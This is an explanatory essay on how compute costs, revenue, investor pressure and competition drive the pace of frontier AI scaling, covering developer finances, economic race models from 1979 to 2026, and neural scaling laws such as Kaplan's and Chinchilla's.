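# Economic incentives and compute demand as drivers of the pace of frontier AI scaling

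## How a frontier AI developer spends and earns

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their largest expense is compute, which means either the computing work needed to train, study and run their models or the chips and data centres that do it. Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of that growth comes from serving more customers and from scaling, which means making a model more capable by using more compute for training, research or each answer.

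### One stock of chips, three uses

Training produces a model. It begins with a long run over text, mostly from the internet, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how those attempts are graded. Research experiments are smaller runs in which staff try out a new design, data source or training method, and many of them fail. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests from paying customers, free users or the developer's own engineers.

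Largely the same chips can do all of this work. In the IPO prospectus it published in October 2026, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Researchers cannot use a chip while it is serving customers. Only the accounts separate these uses. Anthropic records spending on inference for paying customers as cost of revenue, the serving cost, and spending on training, experiments and internal use as research and development. Sales and marketing includes the cut that partners take for reselling the models. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after serving cost, before subtracting research spending or the partners' cut.

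A developer has to arrange this capacity well before it needs it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic bought the capacity it used in 2026 about 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, and when demand exceeds that capacity it rents short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer pays for the capacity even if demand falls short and some of it goes unused.

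Cloud companies bear the capital expenditure (capex) for most of this hardware and rent it to the developer. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Anthropic has begun to procure chips itself and install them in rented buildings. According to *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026), this shift is likely to absorb much of its cash.

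Amodei gave Patel a toy model of how ordering compute early affects a developer's results. Suppose a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half the chips serve customers and bring in $150 billion, and the other half train the next model, so the profit is $50 billion. Now suppose demand differs from the forecast while the compute bill and prices stay the same. If customers use only $30 billion worth of compute, revenue is $90 billion, the developer loses $10 billion, and researchers have $70 billion worth of compute. If customers use $70 billion worth, profit rises to $110 billion and research gets only $30 billion worth. The developer chooses how much compute to buy, but demand largely determines how it is divided between customers and research. Weak sales can therefore speed up research for a year while making the following year harder to pay for.

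Patel objected that a company expecting huge gains from better models should put more than half its compute into training. Amodei replied that returns diminish. Raising the share from 50% to 70%, he argued, multiplies training compute by only 1.4 and yields a slightly better model, and the same money may do more if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

### Where the money comes from

Businesses and programmers mostly pay by the token, a small unit of text. Their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and each request adds to the charge. Individuals can instead pay a flat monthly subscription, so their payment does not rise with use. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Amodei about a programmer who had got $6,000 worth of use, at API prices, from a $200 monthly plan.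 Amodei answered that Anthropic had since adjusted its limits and was not losing money. Both statements can be true, because the API price of that use is different from what it cost to serve. Strictly speaking, use is subsidised when it is priced below the cost of serving it and investors, partners or other customers pay the difference.

Free use brings in no direct revenue, but it promotes the paid plans. OpenAI has also begun to show advertisements to some users of its chatbot ChatGPT. Developers also earn money through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's model Claude to their business customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in the Hindustan Times (2026).

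Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion between April and June 2026, a run rate of about $46 billion. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

Frontier AI developers need chips before they can make sales, so they rely on outside funding. Menlo Ventures, an early venture investor in Anthropic, put money in during 2023, when the company had neither a product nor revenue. Amazon has since invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to the Hindustan Times. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, so critics call the deals circular. Lenders fund Anthropic's chips indirectly. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt. Anthropic listed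 on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to the company, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a private sale of another $26 billion, according to Israel National News in *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

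Some headline losses have little to do with this spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments, which grew more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss, which is the loss from running the business, was $693 million.

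### Why a company can lose money on profitable models

Amodei gave his best-known account of these economics to Kantrowitz in July 2025 and to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that August. In it, a developer trains a model for $100 million in 2023. The model earns $200 million in 2024, while the developer spends $1 billion on a successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, while the developer spends $10 billion on a third model.

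| Year | Training the next model ($m) | Earnings from the previous model ($m) | Company's result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 200 | −800 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 |

In this example, each finished model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company loses more each year. Amodei said that the figures were not Anthropic's. In his conversation with Collison, he also left out the cost of serving the models, so the $200 million and $2 billion are best read as revenue after inference costs. He included that cost in a later version, which he gave to Patel. In that version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion, while its successor costs $10 billion to train.

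If a developer spent C on training last year, the resulting model earns m times that amount this year, and training spending grows by a factor of g each year, then this year's result is (m − g) × C. With m at 2 and g at 10, the company loses eight times last year's training bill. With m still at 2, it breaks even if g is 2 and makes a profit equal to C if spending stays flat. The loss in the first case comes entirely from the speed of scaling, since each model earns twice its training cost in all three cases.

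That is a good answer to anyone who takes an annual loss as proof that AI models are unprofitable. It is less reassuring, because the claim that every model is profitable covers only models that have already been sold. At the end of 2025 in the example, the first two models have made a combined profit of 1,100, while the third has cost 10,000 and earned nothing.

At least one real model seems to have fallen short of this pattern. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI's revenue exceeded its inference costs by about $2 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, and that the company spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed to stay on top for about ten months to recover that spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken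 it within three. The estimate depends on how research spending is divided among models, and Sevilla and colleagues concede that there is no clean way to do this, since much of the work behind GPT-5 will also serve its successors. Still, Amodei's example leaves out how long a model keeps earning, and rivals can shorten that period.

Anthropic's results have since moved in the opposite direction from the example. Its operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and it made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, well short of the example's tenfold, and revenue was growing even faster.

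If the 10,000 model brings in only 2,000 in 2026, because users see no reason to pay more than they paid for its predecessor, it loses 8,000, about seven times what the two earlier models made together. Amodei described this case to Collison as a one-time overshoot, after which the business returns to its earlier size. That seems too mild, because chips are ordered so far ahead. By the time sales disappoint, the developer has already signed for the next generation's chips, at a cost of 100,000 if the example's pattern holds, and under a take-or-pay contract it owes the money regardless. Amodei made this point himself to Patel six months later, saying that a company that buys $1 trillion of compute a year and takes in $800 billion goes bankrupt, and that no hedge can save it.

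If the developer instead stops after the third model, and that model earns 20,000 as planned, it takes in 20,000 that year and spends nothing on training. If it kept training spending at 10,000 a year, it would still have 10,000 left. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point in terms of compute. At a gross margin of 50%, a developer that uses half its compute to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half. But if its compute must triple every year, and it wants as much for research now as it will use to serve customers next year, it needs one and a half times its current total compute for research.

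Amodei has given different answers about how long a developer's existing models would stay profitable if it stopped investing in the next one. He told Kantrowitz that such a company would probably have a viable business. Kantrowitz replied that freely downloadable models would catch up and customers would switch. Amodei called those models a red herring, since somebody still has to pay to run them, but by February 2026 he had accepted the larger point, telling Patel that a developer that only serves its current models falls behind and has no demand. The two answers are easier to reconcile if one developer stopping is distinguished from all of them stopping. A developer that stops alone keeps its customers until a rival has something better. If all of them stopped together, their existing models would continue to earn money, though price competition could still reduce margins.

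### Four possible drivers of the pace

The simplest explanation for continued scaling is that better models do work that weaker ones cannot, and buyers pay for it. In the Kantrowitz interview, Amodei gave the example of a model that improves from undergraduate to doctoral level in biochemistry. He said perhaps 1% of consumers would care, while a drug company such as Pfizer might pay ten times more. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures holds nearly the opposite view. In remarks reported by Inc. Russia, he argues that today's models are good enough for the existing market and that a 20 to 30% slowdown in their improvement would not change developers' economics, because what the market lacks is compute. Murphy's firm holds a stake in Anthropic worth about $14 billion, so he has reason to play down a slowdown. But his argument separates demand for more use of a model from demand for a better model,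 a distinction that is easy to miss because both appear as demand for chips.

Subsidised use could inflate either kind of demand. If customers pay less than the cost of serving them, they will use more than they would at full price, and the developer may order next year's chips based on that higher usage. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cut prices on its lower-cost models and said that usage rose, but a price cut is a subsidy only if the new price is below cost. Customers' response to price increases is better evidence of whether subsidies have inflated demand.

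Investment pressure would push developers to scale because their investors expect growth and because they have to pay for contracts they have already signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Patel repeats an industry joke that the point of inference revenue is to persuade investors to fund bigger training runs. If there is some truth in the joke, sales are partly a way to raise money for scaling, and spending should depend on investor sentiment as well as customer demand. Anthropic's leadership denies that such pressure determines its decisions. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required to train and release models, and said that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure".

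Competition can push a developer to scale even when its customers' needs are met and its shareholders are patient. Those customers may still switch to a slightly better model at the same price, so each developer has to keep improving to hold its place. Second Thoughts, in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), counts only five companies that have been able to spend what a frontier model costs, and considers the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models come to automate the research that improves them. A developer that scales to keep up with its rivals could slow down without losing its place if they did too, but one that scales because its customers need more would still give up sales.

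## Economic models of development races, 1979 to 2019

Economists began to model research races decades before AI developers faced one. They wanted to know how competition changes the amount a firm spends on pursuing a discovery. In the best-known models, competition makes the discovery happen sooner. Whether each firm also spends more depends on how it pays for research, how much the winner gains and what the losers keep.

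### What an incumbent gains from replacing its own product

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses a cheaper production process to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns 100 a year and would earn 150 with the new process, it gains only 50 by inventing it. If the process is good enough to make the old one obsolete, the outside inventor gains the full 150, because it had no earlier profit to lose. Arrow showed that the monopolist also gains less than the inventor from smaller improvements, where the old process still limits what the inventor can charge. Economists call this the replacement effect, a name that Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits to Tirole.

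Arrow's monopolist is safe from entry because nobody else can invent. He considered a firm closer to the competitive case if its monopoly is temporary and others can challenge it with their own innovations. A frontier AI developer is in this position. It might hold back a new AI model until the old one had paid for itself if it had no rivals, but competition may take the old model's sales whether or not it waits.

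The threat of entry can even make the incumbent spend the most. Gilbert describes a model that he and Newbery published in 1982, in which the highest bidder is certain to win the patent on a new technology. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 while it is alone. If a newcomer wins the patent, the incumbent's profit falls to 30 and the newcomer earns 40. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer will pay at most 40. But Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent invests less than its challenger when research may fail and the invention would make the old technology obsolete.

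### Paying at the start or paying until someone wins

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between identical firms for one prize. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, and a larger payment buys a higher chance of success in any given year. Loury found that adding a rival to a race of two or more firms lowers each firm's investment, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation under the same title, kept the prize and the element of chance but had firms pay continuously until one succeeds. In their version, each firm spends more as rivals are added.

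The formulas show where the difference comes from. Let V be the prize, h the firm's own success rate, a the combined success rate of its rivals, r the interest rate and x the firm's spending. Leaving out fixed costs, the expected profits are:

- Loury: Vh/(a + h + r) − x
- Lee and Wilde: (Vh − x)/(a + h + r)

Faster rivals raise *a*, which shrinks the expected prize in both formulas. In Loury's model the firm still bears all of *x*, because it has already paid. In Lee and Wilde's model the expected bill also shrinks, because payments end when a rival succeeds. Rivalry also makes hurrying more valuable, since a firm with rivals may win a prize it would otherwise have lost, whereas a lone firm only gets its prize earlier. In Lee and Wilde's model this added value of hurrying outweighs the fall in the expected prize.

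In one example, the prize is 1,000, the interest rate is 10%, and the yearly success rate is 0.02 times the square root of spending.

| Firms | Loury: each firm's payment at the start | Loury: expected years to first success | Lee and Wilde: each firm's spending per year | Lee and Wilde: expected years to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 4.8 | 38 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 121 | 2.3 | 59 | 3.3 |
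| 4 | 86 | 1.3 | 77 | 1.4 |

In this example, even under Loury's assumptions, the first rival raises each firm's spending, and only later rivals lower it. Under Lee and Wilde's, each firm's yearly spending keeps rising as rivals join, but the race becomes so much shorter that each firm's expected total spending falls, from a present value of 171 for a lone firm to 96 for each of four. The two models are more similar than they look, since in this example both have combined spending rising and someone succeeding sooner as more firms join.

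A frontier developer's take-or-pay contract for a data centre resembles Loury's upfront payment, while its salaries and short-term chip rentals are closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. But the developer's race has no obvious end, since whoever trains the best AI model has to start on the next one. The economists Levin and Reiss called many economic models of this generation "stark and highly stylized", and these models are mainly useful here for showing which assumptions matter.

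Loury also concluded that each firm invests more than is best for society. A firm gains by beating a rival to the prize, although society gets one discovery either way and pays for the duplicated effort.

### A contest for a fixed prize

A simpler contest, which ignores timing, makes this duplication easy to calculate. Each firm's chance of winning the prize V equals its share of all spending. A firm that spends x against rivals who together spend Y expects to make Vx/(x + Y) − x. Another dollar raises its expected prize by VY/(x + Y)², and the firm keeps spending until that gain has fallen to one dollar. With n equal firms, Y is (n − 1)x, so each firm spends

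x = V(n − 1)/n².

With a prize of 1,000, two firms each spend 250 (500 in total) and expect a profit of 250. Four firms each spend 187.5 (750 in total) and expect a profit of only 62.5. A lone firm would need to spend almost nothing, since nobody else could win. As the number of firms grows beyond two, each firm spends less, but total spending rises towards the full value of the prize.

If the two firms agree to spend 25 each, each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected profit rises from 250 to 475. But if one firm keeps to 25, the other does best by spending about 133, which gives it an 84% chance of winning and an expected profit of about 709. The firm that kept the agreement then has an expected profit of about 133. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to break the agreement, even though both would gain from a slower race.

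Several things missing from this contest would change the numbers:

- **Second prizes.** If the loser keeps customers worth 400, the firms are really competing for the other 600, and two firms spend 150 each.
- **Spillovers.** If one firm's discoveries help its rivals, through published papers or staff who change jobs, it gains less of a lead from its own spending.
- **Limited funds.** If one firm can raise only 100, the other does best by spending about 216, so a poorer rival also slows the richer one.
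- **Harm to outsiders.** Neither firm counts damage to people who are not its customers, so the race may be too fast even when both firms make money.

The prize is also fixed, so spending determines who wins it but not its size. If a better AI model makes customers willing to pay more, developers would do some of this spending even without rivals. Heavy spending is therefore weak evidence that developers are racing.

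### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, which may cause a disaster. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team therefore does not care who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

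If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. When μ is large, skill affects who wins more than skipped precautions do, so teams choose more safety.

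If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but the threat of being overtaken limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%.

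The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually raise it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge in some cases and safer in others. With two fully hostile teams and μ increased to 2, the risk is 33% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public.

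*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later narrowed that finding. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, but in this one a small lead only improves a team's odds. Public knowledge of capabilities is then more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge reduces the risk on balance, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

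*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that do not buy compute and whose capability is determined by chance. It explains why a developer might shorten its testing to go faster, but not why it might order more chips. Its percentages also depend on the assumption that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, a rate that nobody has measured for real AI systems.

### When caution pays

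Companies often make more money by being careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, explain when this should hold. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one pay more for the safe one, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Liability law makes the company pay for harm it causes, and regulation can rule out the most careless choices. They think these pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain from releasing products early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

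They expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers, and often developers, cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe may cost more than a company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the worst harms.

More recent papers support both halves of this argument. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer product. Competition among the firms generally raises the provider's investment in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should encourage developers to prevent many kinds of accident. It also argues that developers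 neglect research into rare catastrophes, since that research brings no such commercial return.

Where these incentives fall short, Askell and colleagues treat caution as a problem of cooperation. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and the companies can go on competing in everything else. Take two developers with these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
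|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 60 | 10 |
| Developer rushes | 80 | 30 |

In the first table, rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, even though each would get 60 if both were careful and only 30 if both rushed. If liability cuts the payoff from rushing alone from 80 to 50, being careful becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If loyal customers also raise the payoff from being careful alone from 10 to 20, a probability above one-half is enough. Without such changes, no amount of trust would make a purely self-interested developer careful. Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later.

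### If the winner does not take all

Askell and colleagues grant that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they cite work arguing that this advantage is often larger than the advantage of moving first. They analyse the more pessimistic case, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

The sales described so far do not seem to go to a single winner, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions from competing AI models. Leads can also be short, as GPT-5's was. A short lead is worth less than a permanent one, which might seem to imply that developers should spend less to gain it.

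That conclusion does not follow, because short leads spread the spending out without reducing it. Suppose a permanent lead would earn 1,000 over four years, or 250 a year, but a real lead lasts only one year before the firms compete again. Two firms in the contest above would each spend 62.5 on every yearly round, or 250 over the four years, the same amount each would spend on a single race for the permanent lead.

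Firms spend more when customers switch freely. In the basic contest, a firm that outspends its only rival by 10% wins 52.4% of the time. If buyers respond more sharply, so that the odds depend on spending raised to the power 1.5, the same firm wins 53.6% of the time. That small change raises each firm's equilibrium spending from 250 to 375.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, have the opposite effect if they follow the frontier within months. The price of running one need not cover any of the cost of developing it, although Amodei is right that somebody has to pay to run it. Once an open model matches the best model of a few months earlier, a developer can charge little more than the running cost for that level of capability. The prize is then limited to what customers will pay for the newest few months of progress. Racing is hard to fund if there are few such customers, but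 the prize may still be large if they are the drug companies and software firms that pay most. The developer has to win it again each time the open models catch up. A lag of a few months therefore makes a permanent winner less likely, but developers may still have to race.

Some patent-race models produce lasting leaders. In the models Gilbert surveys where progress is certain and experience accumulates, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then act as if it had no rival. Where discovery is uncertain, laggards can catch up, and in simulations by Doraszelski the leader sometimes eases off while the follower spends more. AI would move towards the first kind of race if a leader's models sped up its own research enough to widen its lead each year. The present market offers little support for a winner-take-all outcome, so anyone who still expects one has to rely on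 a mechanism like this.

### Recent models of frontier developers

Economists have since written models with these companies in mind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three influences on a firm's speed: the contest for a prize, how heavily the firm discounts the future, and the part of a shared disaster risk that falls on others. A developer without rivals would still discount the future, so removing the contest would not necessarily produce the pace that society wants.

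The same paper describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster threatens both. They can keep racing forever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because firms that slow down together over many years each need to know whether the other has secretly sped up. Ignorance was safest in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the teams in that model choose only once and have no agreement to keep.

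*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs assumed in the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In that argument, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that advocates may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If a rival would otherwise have held back, racing creates some of the danger it was meant to counter.

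*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money at once, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The level of risk affected behaviour, but so did early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind. This suggests that a person's appetite for risk is a poor guide to their behaviour in a race. The participants had no investors or customers, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the results don't establish how large the effect is at a frontier developer.

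## Scaling laws and the first spending boom, 2019 to 2024

Economic models of races assume that a firm gets further by spending more. In 2019 nobody could say how much further extra spending would take an AI developer. OpenAI set out that year to raise billions of dollars because its most impressive systems had used the most compute. In January 2020 its researchers published a formula linking compute to results. Investors could then fund a bigger model with a fairly predictable technical score, although the formula did not predict revenue.

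### Why OpenAI took on investors

OpenAI began as a non-profit with $1 billion from wealthy backers. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, explained why this was no longer enough. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his commitment and left the board in 2018. OpenAI also rented its servers at market rates, while rivals such as Google belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses.

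In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to scale much faster than first planned and would need billions of dollars for cloud compute, staff and supercomputers. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the original non-profit, whose board kept control of the company. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk from a Stanford University entrepreneurship programme, the speaker says that staying a non-profit would have been preferable if data centres had not cost so much.

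A cap of 100 times the investment makes sense only if the potential returns are enormous. OpenAI expected that success would create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the structure had suited a time when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, according to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*. OpenAI therefore designed its funding for a nearly winner-take-all race, but the market has not developed that way so far.

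Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In OpenAI's announcement (2019), its chairman Greg Brockman wrote that the obvious way to cover the cost of compute was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus. OpenAI planned to license some of its technology instead. Kahn pointed out that part of Microsoft's money might come back to it as cloud purchases. Critics now see the same circularity in Anthropic's deals. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the $1 billion petty cash compared with what OpenAI expected to need.

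OpenAI first scaled up because it believed that compute would lead to AGI and because it was competing with laboratories that had more compute. Customer demand had little to do with it, since OpenAI had no major product to sell, and became a plausible explanation for scaling only later.

### What ten times the compute buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most of the researchers, including Amodei, then worked at OpenAI. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%.

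They found that loss L falls with training compute C according to a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. This holds if the developer picks the best model size for its budget and has enough text. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the formula gives:

| Training compute | Loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability of the correct token |
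|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | – | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 0.29 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 0.26 | 12% |

Each row needs ten times as much compute as the one before and brings a slightly smaller improvement. Kaplan and colleagues noted these diminishing returns, but the result was attractive because it was regular, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could train a series of small, cheap models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a model it could afford to train only once. The details of a model's design also mattered much less than its size. A developer that could raise money could therefore make progress without waiting for a new idea.

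The line is fitted to measurements, and no theory guarantees that it continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, recommends treating such laws as local descriptions because their slopes differ between experiments. Kaplan and colleagues expected theirs to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, though they thought this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. A petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations a second for one day. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 200,000 petaflop-days by the usual estimates, so developers were by then spending well beyond the range in which the original formula was expected to work.

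### A better recipe for the same money

The scaling laws were expected to fail partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues advised spending a larger compute budget. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as much text. As budgets kept growing, the model would eventually be too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

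Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step and should decline towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, and a loss measured halfway through a long run is worse than the loss of a shorter run planned to end at that point. This led them to underestimate how much could be learned from less text. They had also relied mostly on much smaller models.

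Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier and larger model.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. It was also cheaper to run. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, so Chinchilla needed about a quarter of Gopher's compute to serve the same request. A developer that expects many customers may want to train an even smaller model on even more text, because it pays for the extra training once and saves on every request afterwards.

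Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited number of parameters N, and the third is the loss added by its limited training text D. The fitted value of E is 1.69. Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to that and its limited text adds 0.25, for a total of 1.99. Chinchilla has fewer parameters but more text, so the additions are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Gopher's developers would have done better to spend less on parameters and more on training text.

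*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed these fitted values and their narrow margins of error, so the second decimal place is doubtful. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached nearly the same recipe by two other methods that do not depend on this formula.

### How a small fall in loss can be worth a large outlay

By these figures, Chinchilla's loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, yet it did noticeably better on the exam questions. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They also said that nobody yet knew how much a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks.

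The value of a lower loss depends on what customers want done, because small gains in accuracy add up over long tasks. In a 100-step programming job where one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds 13% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.5% it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone who asks only one-step questions would hardly notice the difference between these models, but a software company might go from not using the model at all to relying on it every day. These numbers are only illustrative, since real models can notice and repair some of their errors.

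Customers also have to pay for the improvement. Suppose a developer is deciding between a $100 million training run and a $1 billion one, and the cheaper model would earn $200 million a year after serving costs. If the better model would earn $1.5 billion a year, the developer recovers the extra $900 million in about eight months. If it would earn only $500 million, that takes three years, and by then a rival will probably have something better. The better model's loss could be the same in both cases. Investors could use scaling laws to estimate how much a given budget would reduce loss, but they had to guess at usefulness and revenue.

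### Are the returns to scale good or bad?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in January 2025 that the scaling laws show very poor returns. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the exponent of 0.05 means that compute has to grow with the twentieth power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. He also noted that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He suggested that people in most fields would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would not see needing that much as a sign of success.

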